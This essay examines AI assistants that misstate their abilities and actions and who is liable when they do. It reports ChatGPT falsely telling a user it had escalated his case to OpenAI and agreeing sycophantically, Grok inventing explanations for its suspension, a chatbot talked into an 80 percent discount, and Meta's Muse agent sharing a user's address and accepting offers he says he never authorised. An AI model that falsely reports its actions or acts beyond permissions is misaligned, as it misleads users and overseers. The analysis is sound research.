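Suppose a customer tells Ask Harbour that its last answer was useless and that the bank should be told. The assistant replies, "I've passed your complaint to our customer care team." But Harbour has not connected the assistant to any tool for sending complaints, so it could not have done this.

As with the promised refund, the model has produced what an employee would plausibly write. In the emails and support forums it learned from, employees often answer complaints with a sentence like this one, and most of them had just used a ticketing system. The text includes their replies but usually doesn't show that they used the system first. The model therefore learns that the sentence tends to follow a complaint, but has little evidence from which to learn that it should also follow an action.

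Developers then have people, or a second model that imitates their preferences, compare possible replies, and they train the model to give the preferred kind more often. A promise to pass on a complaint sounds more helpful than an admission that nobody will see it, and a judge who reads only the text can't tell that the promise won't be kept. Developers can reduce the problem by checking replies against a record of tool calls, but only for the kinds of claim they think to check.

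The context may not correct the mistake either. The software normally adds a description of a tool only when a deployer connects it, so if there is no tool for sending complaints, the context usually doesn't include the fact that the assistant cannot send them. A model can learn to treat a missing description as a missing tool, but the many examples of helpful employees in its training text make this harder.

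The model also can't report on records that only the company's staff can see. If software scans conversations for signs of danger and alerts only the staff, the model would be guessing if it answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether an alert went out.

Once the false sentence is in the conversation, it becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the customer then asks for proof, such as a reference number, the model may make one up because a plausible continuation would include it.

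### Allan Brooks and the reports to OpenAI

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that over the following weeks ChatGPT praised his idea that numbers can change over time, named it "chronoarithmics" and told him the idea could break the encryption that protects payments. According to the complaint, when he wanted proof, ChatGPT reported successful simulations. When he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it allegedly said no, and that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys".

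According to the complaint, Brooks made more than 50 such requests for a reality check. With ChatGPT's help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies. When they did not answer, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable", although it had no means of detecting any. Brooks finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. Gemini had no special access to the facts, but its context did not include the three weeks in which Brooks and ChatGPT had encouraged each other.

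Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words. His analysis, published in October 2025, highlighted what happened after Brooks stopped believing in the mathematics. Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself because he wanted OpenAI to fix its behaviour for other users. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025), ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It added that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted from the session and that the conversation was awaiting human review "as a high-severity incident".

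When Brooks pressed ChatGPT to prove this, it answered that phrases such as "report yourself" and "I'm in distress" automatically triggered "a critical internal system-level moderation flag", according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. In another exchange that the complaint describes, ChatGPT also claimed to have triggered the flag manually.

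ChatGPT had no function for sending a conversation to human reviewers, and it could not see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler knew how those systems worked, yet the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

Brooks's state of mind does not explain the whole episode. He was already sceptical when he made these requests, and he asked for evidence, as a careful user should. Adler, a former employee with inside knowledge, also found the answers plausible. Futurism quotes his summary that "ChatGPT makes a bunch of false promises."

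Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, probably contributed. A model that agrees with nearly everything a user writes will probably also agree that it has reported itself. Adler ran the conversation through classifiers, programs that label text, which OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. The classifiers marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement".

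Brooks wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's actual support staff, describing the harm and including excerpts from the conversation. Adler found their replies largely generic. One explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called Brooks. The imaginary reporting system, with its severity levels and promises of human review, sounded much more responsive than the real one.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The spokesperson listed referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards and encouragement to take breaks, but did not mention the false claims about reporting.

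The complaint also infers what OpenAI knew from what ChatGPT wrote. On 24 May, ChatGPT listed things Brooks had gone through, such as skipping meals and calling security agencies. According to Tech Justice Law Project, this indicates that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his experience. The list is good evidence that the details were in the model's context, either from the conversation or through ChatGPT's memory feature, but not that anyone at OpenAI had read them.

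### Grok's explanations for its suspension

Brooks asked an assistant to take an action, but people also ask assistants to explain events that involve the assistants themselves. On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users' questions in public posts on X, which xAI owned by then, so users had good reason to think Grok would know what had happened.

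The news agency AFP reported that Grok told users it was suspended after stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Grok also gave other explanations, including a technical bug, X's rules on hateful conduct, and incorrect answers that users had reported. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

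Musk had an interest in denying that his company had censored its own chatbot, so his word alone does not establish the cause. Some of Grok's explanations could both be true, since a post about Gaza might have led users to report it for hateful conduct. But a technical bug would be a separate cause, and Grok presented each explanation as though it had been told the reason. It may have taken some of them from X, which it could search and where many people were already guessing.

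Reporters could compare the explanations because Grok posted them in public. A customer in a private chat would normally see only one, and any of Grok's answers would have seemed coherent on its own. Asking the same question in a new chat is an easy test, though a model can give the same wrong answer twice, as Bard could have done with its claim about Gmail.

### Claims about ability in 19 people's conversations

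Brooks and Grok are single cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in the records of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The records contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

To find harmful cases, the researchers advertised for people whom chatbots had affected badly, received more logs through a support organisation, and left out logs with no sign of delusions. Brooks helped connect them with participants. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so its figures cannot show how often chatbots make false claims in general, or whether false claims are more common in harmful conversations.

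Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, classified every message using 28 labels the researchers had developed. One label covers chatbot messages that misrepresent the chatbot's own abilities. The model applied it to 83,342 messages. On average, these made up 36.7 percent of the chatbot messages in a participant's logs, and every participant received at least five.

That figure covers more than claims like those ChatGPT made to Brooks. The label includes false claims to have accessed private data, claims to have performed physical acts, overconfidence about things nobody could verify, and promises the chatbot could not keep. One example that guided the labelling is a line of erotic roleplay. A participant who asked for such a scene would have received many messages that fit the label without believing any of them.

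The labelling was also unreliable. The researchers checked 20 messages for this label. The model had flagged 14 of them, and the majority of human raters agreed with only five of those. If the same proportion held for all flagged messages, the share would fall from 36.7 percent to about 13 percent. But 14 messages are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers thought the human majority had wrongly rejected at least one. The raters also often disagreed with one another, which suggests that the category is hard to apply even for people who know it well.

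Moore and colleagues also examined how long conversations continued after each kind of message, comparing messages at the same relative point in a conversation. Conversations tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, and this was among the seven strongest such associations. After claims of sentience, the remaining conversation was more than 50 percent longer. A chatbot that promises to keep working on someone's invention gives that person a reason to stay. But the causation could run the other way, because someone already absorbed in a long fantasy will prompt more claims of this sort. Differences between people may also affect the results, since one participant supplied nearly a third of all the messages.

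One participant noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself about what it could access. "Sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't," they wrote to it, adding that they no longer knew what to believe. Yet the same message began by asserting that the chatbot did have access to all of it.

### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

An assistant that can't report what happened to a complaint might still describe its usual behaviour accurately. If so, a cautious customer using Ask Harbour could ask whether it ever claims to have checked an account when it hasn't. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can describe themselves accurately by comparing their predictions about their own behaviour with what they did.

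The study ran nine sets of behavioural tests on 12 model entries from six developers, including recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, both with and without extended reasoning. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects. The model then had to estimate its rate for each subject. Other tests covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking policies while acting as an agent.

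The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions followed the measured rates perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not follow them at all.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
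| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, without asking any model | 0.53 |

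Models' predictions of their own behavior from a description alone were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.04. Seeing the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24, probably because the items helped the models apply what they knew about AI assistants as a group. The models did just as well when they saw the same items but were asked about AI agents in general. A model with private knowledge of its own habits should have done better when asked about itself.

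This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to the model. It was only about 4 percent for a test of academic ability, where models tend to find the same subjects hard, but up to about 97 percent for tests of whether agents follow policies. In the two policy tests, models predicted better when asked about themselves, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, than when asked the general question, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the same behaviour about equally well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so this advantage doesn't look like self-knowledge either. Any forecast is difficult in these tests because they involve long interactions and the models saw only how each one began.

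The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to an objecting user on any subject. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what set them apart.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about that behaviour. But the training also changed how the model behaved, so its predictions partly described its earlier behaviour.

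None of the tests asked models which tools they had. But the results suggest that an assistant's assurance about its own honesty would be weak evidence for the Harbour customer. It would be a plausible description of AI assistants in general, slightly biased in the assistant's favour.

### Experiments that found limited introspection

Other researchers have found that models can sometimes report things about themselves that an outsider would struggle to learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a different model to make the same predictions about the target model, using the same records of its behaviour. The target model still predicted itself better, the kind of advantage that Blandfort and Pawar did not find. This advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such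 as those that required longer answers.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2025) described a more direct test that changed the model's internal activity. Lindsey identified a pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, then added it while the model was working on an unrelated text. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials, and it rarely reported a thought when none had been injected. In the successful trials, it often named the concept before writing anything else that could have given it away, so it wasn't simply reading its own output. Lindsey still described the ability as unreliable.

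Models can also give a false account of how they reached an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, instead of the one it had used.

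A broader test, *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models from 2025 and earlier more than 14,000 items covering 15 abilities. Some items asked whether the model could solve a question it had just attempted. Others asked which of two plans it could carry out, such as persuading someone with thoughtful replies or with its beauty. The models generally beat chance, and the best overall score was close to the averages of three groups of people, but most models fell well short of people in metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and self-awareness.

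A model can answer the question about beauty without examining itself, using only the general knowledge that language models have no bodies. Li and colleagues did not also ask the question about AI systems in general, so their scores can't distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge the way Blandfort and Pawar's comparison can.

The positive and negative findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Lindsey tested whether a model could detect a state inside its own network, and Binder and colleagues tested whether training could teach it to predict short answers. Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested whether untrained self-descriptions predict behaviour across many situations. A model might detect some internal states and still know little about how it tends to behave.

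Even perfect introspection by the model would not have helped Brooks, because whether his report reached OpenAI's staff depended on software outside the network. Likewise, a flawless record of Ask Harbour's own processing would not show whether a bank employee had approved a refund.

### What developers tell models to say

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The December 2025 version says that by default they should not mislead users, and that they should disclose relevant abilities and limits without being asked. It also says they should not make sales for OpenAI a goal. Brooks's complaint quotes ChatGPT urging him earlier that year to buy a subscription that would "let us collaborate almost like lab partners". That statement both promoted the product and described what the paid version would do for him.

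Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. It should also assess Anthropic's conduct and products as candidly as it would anyone else's. A deployer may give Claude another name and personality and keep the underlying model confidential. Claude may then decline to say which model it is, but it should not directly deny being Claude. If Harbour used Claude under these rules, a customer who asked who made Ask Harbour might get no clear answer and could go on believing that the bank had built it.

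General rules about honesty work only where the model has the relevant information. A model that has learned to answer complaints with "I've passed this on" may break the rule when nothing in its context shows that the claim is false. System prompts can address this more directly by supplying specific facts. The prompts Anthropic published for Claude in May 2025 listed the company's models and products. They also told Claude to say it didn't know about prices, message limits or how to use the app, and to direct people to the support site. xAI's published prompts for Grok similarly told it that it didn't know subscription prices and should send users to the company's website.

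Under that month's prompts, Claude was also to tell dissatisfied users that it could not learn from the current conversation, but that they could press the "thumbs down" button to send feedback to Anthropic. Brooks needed a similar answer from ChatGPT in the same month, one that accurately stated what the assistant couldn't do and then gave a working way to reach the company.

Instructing a model to rely on its own knowledge can backfire when it doesn't have the knowledge it needs. In July 2025, after Grok had repeated things that people online had written about it, xAI added a line to one of its published prompts telling Grok not to trust outside sources on its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to rely on its own knowledge instead. That may be sensible when people online are making up a personality for Grok, but it would be poor advice for a question about why X had suspended Grok's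 account, because Grok could only learn the reason from outside sources.

Harbour could prevent much of the trouble with two sentences in its system prompt: "You cannot view accounts, issue refunds or forward complaints. If a customer asks for any of these, say so and give the bank's phone number." The model might still fail to follow these instructions, particularly in a long conversation. Nolan notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in longer chats. The bank could catch some of these failures by having separate software check phrases such as "I've checked" against the record of tool calls before the customer sees them.

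The bank would also have to keep the prompt up to date. If it connected the refund tool but left the prompt unchanged, the assistant might tell customers that it could not issue refunds, even though it now could.

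## When an assistant appears to speak for the company

If Ask Harbour promises a customer a $35 refund that nobody at the bank approved, a court could still order the bank to pay it. The court's decision would depend partly on what the customer could reasonably conclude from the assistant's words.

A customer may suppose that her bank's assistant knows the bank's policy, states the bank's position, and can commit the bank to paying. An experienced employee answering a routine question usually does all three, but an assistant can do any one without the others.

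ChatGPT, for example, can search the web and quote an airline's refund rules correctly. It then has the policy in its context, but ChatGPT does not speak for the airline and cannot commit the airline to a refund. Harbour could add a sentence opposing a proposed cap on overdraft fees to its assistant's system prompt. If the assistant repeated that sentence, it would be stating the bank's position, even if it had no information about the bank's own fee rules and no power to waive a fee. Or Harbour could give the assistant a tool that refunds up to $50 without any rules for using it. The assistant could then commit the bank's money without knowing the refund policy, and a refund would not mean that the bank thought the fee was wrong.

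An assistant with no refund tool can also cost a company money if the law holds the company to what the assistant wrote, as happened to Air Canada in a dispute over two plane tickets.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel.

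Moffatt bought a ticket out for C$794.98 and one back for C$845.38. He applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

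Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. It made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
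4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another, or to check one against the other.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages were roughly the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which is what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true. Rivers found that the airline had carelessly given out false information, not that the chatbot had the power to grant a discount.

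The decision carries little legal weight despite its fame. Steve Hedley, a legal scholar, described it within days as low-level and "rather superficially analyzed" (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline, represented by an employee, did not file the contract terms it relied on or describe how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Rivers therefore never had to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care for a system whose deployer cannot fully predict its answers.

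### Later rulings in Germany and China

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm went further on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, had asked it for an injunction against Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments. The company's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. In two further answers it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training.

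Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no false claims about the two doctors. The judges replied that the chatbot was still a technical means of communicating with customers and that Aesthetify had enough control over it. They noted how easily the company had fixed it. After a warning letter from the association, Aesthetify instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word.

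Aesthetify also argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges rejected this and held that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They cited no research, and the studies described earlier have mixed results on this. The judges had a better argument in Aesthetify's own conduct, because a company is unlikely to install a chatbot that it expects customers to distrust.

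The Hamm ruling reaches further than *Moffatt* because nobody had to show a loss. It rests on a law against misleading commercial practices, and the court ordered the company to stop making the claims. The judges left open whether a company must answer for a false reply that a user provokes with a leading question. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) described the case in June as still on appeal.

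Other German courts have held companies responsible for what their systems publish about third parties. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable after the chatbot falsely claimed that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI search summaries that made false claims about two publishers. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the Munich court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google contests the ruling, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

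The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided the other way in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot invented a campus and insisted that it was real. It then promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that Liang sue in that court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains why Liang lost. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise itself. It was also not the developer's agent, and the developer had not used it to express any intention to pay. Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because the output of such systems is uncertain. The court also found that the developer had taken reasonable care, partly because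 it displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the false information had not affected Liang's later decisions, so he had shown no actual harm.

The facts partly explain the difference from *Moffatt*. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and then bought two tickets, whereas Liang asked a general chatbot about a campus its provider did not run and lost nothing. But the Hangzhou court also counted the known unreliability of AI against the user, while the Hamm court did not accept that users could be expected to discount a chatbot's answers.

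Many countries have no ruling on the question. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. A California law passed in 2025, however, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) knew of no reported South African case by October.

### Apparent authority

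Negligent misrepresentation compensates a customer for relying on a false statement. Another doctrine, apparent authority, can entitle her to what the assistant promised. It comes from agency law, which covers people (agents) who act on behalf of someone else (the principal). If a furniture shop seats a man at its sales desk and lets him quote prices, it may have to honour a discount it had privately forbidden him to give.

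The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for US juries, sets out a three-part test. The principal's words or actions must have led the customer to believe that the other party was its agent, she must have relied on this to her detriment, and her reliance must have been reasonable. Under the instruction, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) quotes a leading American summary of the law that likewise requires a belief "traceable to the principal's manifestations".

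If Ask Harbour writes "I am authorised to refund your fee", the sentence alone therefore does not help the customer's case. She would have to point to what the bank did, such as putting its name on the assistant, placing it behind her login and inviting her to ask it about fees. These cues, which also encourage false beliefs about an assistant, would be her main evidence in court.

According to Open Casebook, a related rule called estoppel can apply when a principal knows that a customer wrongly believes someone has authority to act for it and does not take reasonable steps to correct her. If Harbour's staff read the chat logs, saw that the assistant had promised dozens of refunds and did nothing, later customers would have a stronger claim.

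Software probably cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even though the industry calls its products "AI agents". Agency requires the agent's consent, and *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that a bot cannot give it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that the common law does not recognise AI agents as agents. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) suggests using apparent authority as an analogy instead, to ask whether customers could reasonably think that the chatbot acts for the company. *Putting GenAI on Notice* argues that the deployer is responsible either way, as the user of a tool or as the principal of an agent.

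Either way, the customer's belief has to be reasonable. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, discusses an incident that a small British business described on Reddit in February 2026. A customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to invent a discount and raise it to 80 percent. The chatbot then produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system did not accept the code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally have to honour their chatbots' promises, but someone who has persuaded a bot to keep raising a discount to 80 percent would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the owner had agreed. A customer who received 10 percent on her first request would have a much stronger claim.

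### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, an AI support bot for Cursor, an AI programming tool, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

Suppose a programmer who works on a laptop and a desktop gets this reply and buys a second subscription. The table applies the three elements from the US jury instruction and the five from *Moffatt* to her case. Courts elsewhere may word these elements differently.

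| Doctrine | Element | The programmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | The company led her to believe that the bot acted for it | Strong for explaining policy, because Cursor used the bot for support; weak for making policy, which support staff rarely do |
| Apparent authority | She relied on this to her detriment | She paid for a second subscription |
| Apparent authority | Her reliance was reasonable | Probably, since a limit on devices is an ordinary term for software |
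| Negligent misrepresentation | The company owed her a duty of care | Probably, because she was a paying customer |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The statement was untrue | Yes, since the policy did not exist |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company made it negligently | Depends on how Cursor tested the bot and whether anyone checked its answers about policy |
| Negligent misrepresentation | She reasonably relied on it | Probably, unless a notice beside the chat warned her to confirm policies elsewhere |
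| Negligent misrepresentation | She suffered a loss | The price of the second subscription |

Negligent misrepresentation suits the customer better because she only wants her money back. Apparent authority would hold Cursor to the bot's one-device rule, which she has no wish to enforce. It would be more useful if the bot had promised free use on a second device, because she would then want Cursor to keep the promise.

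Neither doctrine would help much if a programmer cancelled her subscription in annoyance. She might have spent a week learning a rival product, a loss that is hard to value in money. Cursor would also have lost a customer because of a rule it never made.

### Grok's apology

In January 2026, news outlets treated an assistant's text as a company's position, a different mistake from the Cursor bot's misstatement of a company's policy. Reuters, CNBC, Newsweek and others ran headlines saying Grok had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors. The text they relied on expressed deep regret over an image of two young girls and added that xAI "is reviewing to prevent future issues".

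Most of the coverage left out the prompt, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*. A user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok also complied with a request for "a defiant non-apology", writing a post that dismissed the image as "just pixels". Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting.

When a company apologises, readers learn that someone with authority has looked into the problem, accepts some of the blame and probably intends to act. They could learn none of this from Grok's note. Techdirt found no evidence that xAI thought its safeguards had failed or was changing anything. It cites a count by *Wired* of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok published in under five minutes. Readers who believed the headlines may have thought that xAI was dealing with the problem. A second request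 to Grok was enough to show that its first answer was unreliable, as with its conflicting explanations of its suspension.

A company can be liable for an assistant's statement even if the statement does not express the company's position. Under the Hamburg court's approach, the operator might be liable for a false claim in one of Grok's public posts. But such a ruling would give no reason to think that anyone at xAI had approved the post or was reviewing Grok's output.

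### Muse and the keyboard

Unlike the Harbour assistant, Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, had real access, and its user says it used that access in ways he never authorised. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming.

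The commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly gives more detail. Robb had listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, and Muse accepted 10. The buyer had brought his wife and daughter, waited about 20 minutes, and left Robb a negative rating. Robb himself had entered his address as the pickup location, and when Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He thought he was allowing Muse to answer messages, and expected it to check with him before accepting an offer.

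Muse therefore had the address and could send messages from Robb's account. Whether it was also authorized to agree a price and give out the address depends on what "Allow Always" covered. Meta was investigating in late September, and Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Muse later told Robb that it had never asked for his consent to share the address, but an assistant's account of itself is weak evidence. Robb ran a better test by telling Muse to stop sharing the address and having friends pose as buyers. He reports that it gave the address out again.

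In this case the user, Robb, risked having to honour the assistant's words. The buyer had good reason to think Robb had accepted $10, because the message came from Robb's own account. He thought he was talking to Robb, not to an agent acting for him.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes, as a technical remedy, a record that would let other people verify what a user has authorised an agent to do. The buyer could then have seen that Muse was allowed to answer questions but not to accept offers. The record would not have stopped Muse from writing that Robb was at home, because Muse was answering a message.

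### Whether liability makes the belief true

These cases suggest an argument against trying to correct what customers believe about an assistant's authority. If the law makes Harbour pay the $35, then a customer who thinks the assistant can commit the bank is now right about any promise she could reasonably take seriously. Legislators and courts could then focus on liability, and customers could go on trusting the assistant as they would a clerk.

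There are good reasons to hold a business liable for what its chatbot says. Hinojosa points out that customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. The business, by contrast, chooses the chatbot, sets its limits and can monitor it. Schneier and Sanders argue that without liability, companies would have a reason to replace human staff with AI systems just to escape responsibility for mistakes. They accept that liability would make some AI services unprofitable. The threat of liability can also change what an assistant says, as at Aesthetify, where a warning letter led to a fix before any judge had ruled.

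However, a legal right helps only customers who use it. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot, waited 15 months for $812.02. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes how a home-warranty company's chatbot agreed to pay Robert Brown, a Utah man, $3,000 for a new air conditioner and assured him several times that the "payout has been initiated". The company refused to pay, and an employee blamed an AI system that had been running for about a week. Brown received his money after a television reporter contacted the company. Few people would go to such trouble over a $35 fee, and customers who never notice that the refund is missing cannot claim it. For most customers, the belief that the assistant can commit the bank would remain false in practice.

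The argument is also partly circular. Liability depends on whether the customer's belief was reasonable, and that depends on what the company told her. Suppose Harbour puts a notice above the chat box stating that the assistant cannot approve refunds. A customer who reads it and relies on a promise anyway has a weaker claim, so her belief becomes false again. General warnings helped the developer in Hangzhou, but Hinojosa argues that boilerplate disclaimers should not protect a business whose chatbot speaks in its voice. A court choosing between these views needs to know what customers understood.

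Most importantly, the argument works only for promises. A bank can make the promise of a refund true by paying it, but it cannot do the same for a false statement about the past or present. The Hamm court could not make Aesthetify's directors specialists, so it ordered the company to stop describing them that way. Robb was not at home when the buyer arrived, and no payment could have changed that. Even in *Moffatt*, the award did not change the airline's policy, so the chatbot's description of it remained wrong.

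Compensation may be enough when a false statement costs someone the price of a ticket, but it would be a poor substitute for the truth for the St Brendan's patient on warfarin. Liability might lead the hospital to have its assistant ask about other medicines. Being asked would make her safer, but her belief that the assistant had read her records would still be false.

The same reply can contain both kinds of statement. Suppose Ask Harbour writes, "I've checked your account. The $35 fee will be refunded, and there are no other unusual charges." The bank can honour the refund whenever the customer complains. But if a thief has been using her card, the assurance about other charges may stop her from checking her statement, so she will not know to complain.

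## Disclosure rules and whether disclosures work

If Harbour, the invented bank, had told its customer at the start that its assistant can't see accounts, she would have phoned the bank instead of waiting for her $35 refund. No court would have had to decide what she could reasonably believe.

A disclosure is a statement to the user about what an AI system is, what it can access or how it can fail. The European Union and several US states now require some chatbots to carry disclosures, and researchers have begun to test whether these change what people think and do. Neither the laws nor the tests have dealt much with what a system can access.

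### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose Harbour puts four sentences above the chat box: "You are talking to an AI. It can make mistakes. Its answers come from our public help pages. It cannot see your account or issue refunds." All four are true, and each corrects a different misunderstanding.

The sentence about AI could correct the belief that a bank employee is typing. That belief can harm customers, who may expect an employee to remember a promise and make sure the bank keeps it. But the sentence doesn't correct the assumption, discussed earlier, that a bank's software must be connected to its accounts.

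The warning about mistakes could correct the belief that the assistant is always right. But it doesn't help the customer decide which answers to doubt, even though Ask Harbour is far more reliable on branch opening hours than on her own fees. She can also accept the warning and still believe that the assistant looked at her account, because human clerks make mistakes too, usually after looking at the customer's account.

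The sentence about sources could correct the belief that an answer came from internal rules or records. Readers would still have to infer from it that the assistant never saw their accounts, which careful readers might do. If the notice lists only the sources behind one answer, as citations do, readers also can't tell what else the assistant could have opened.

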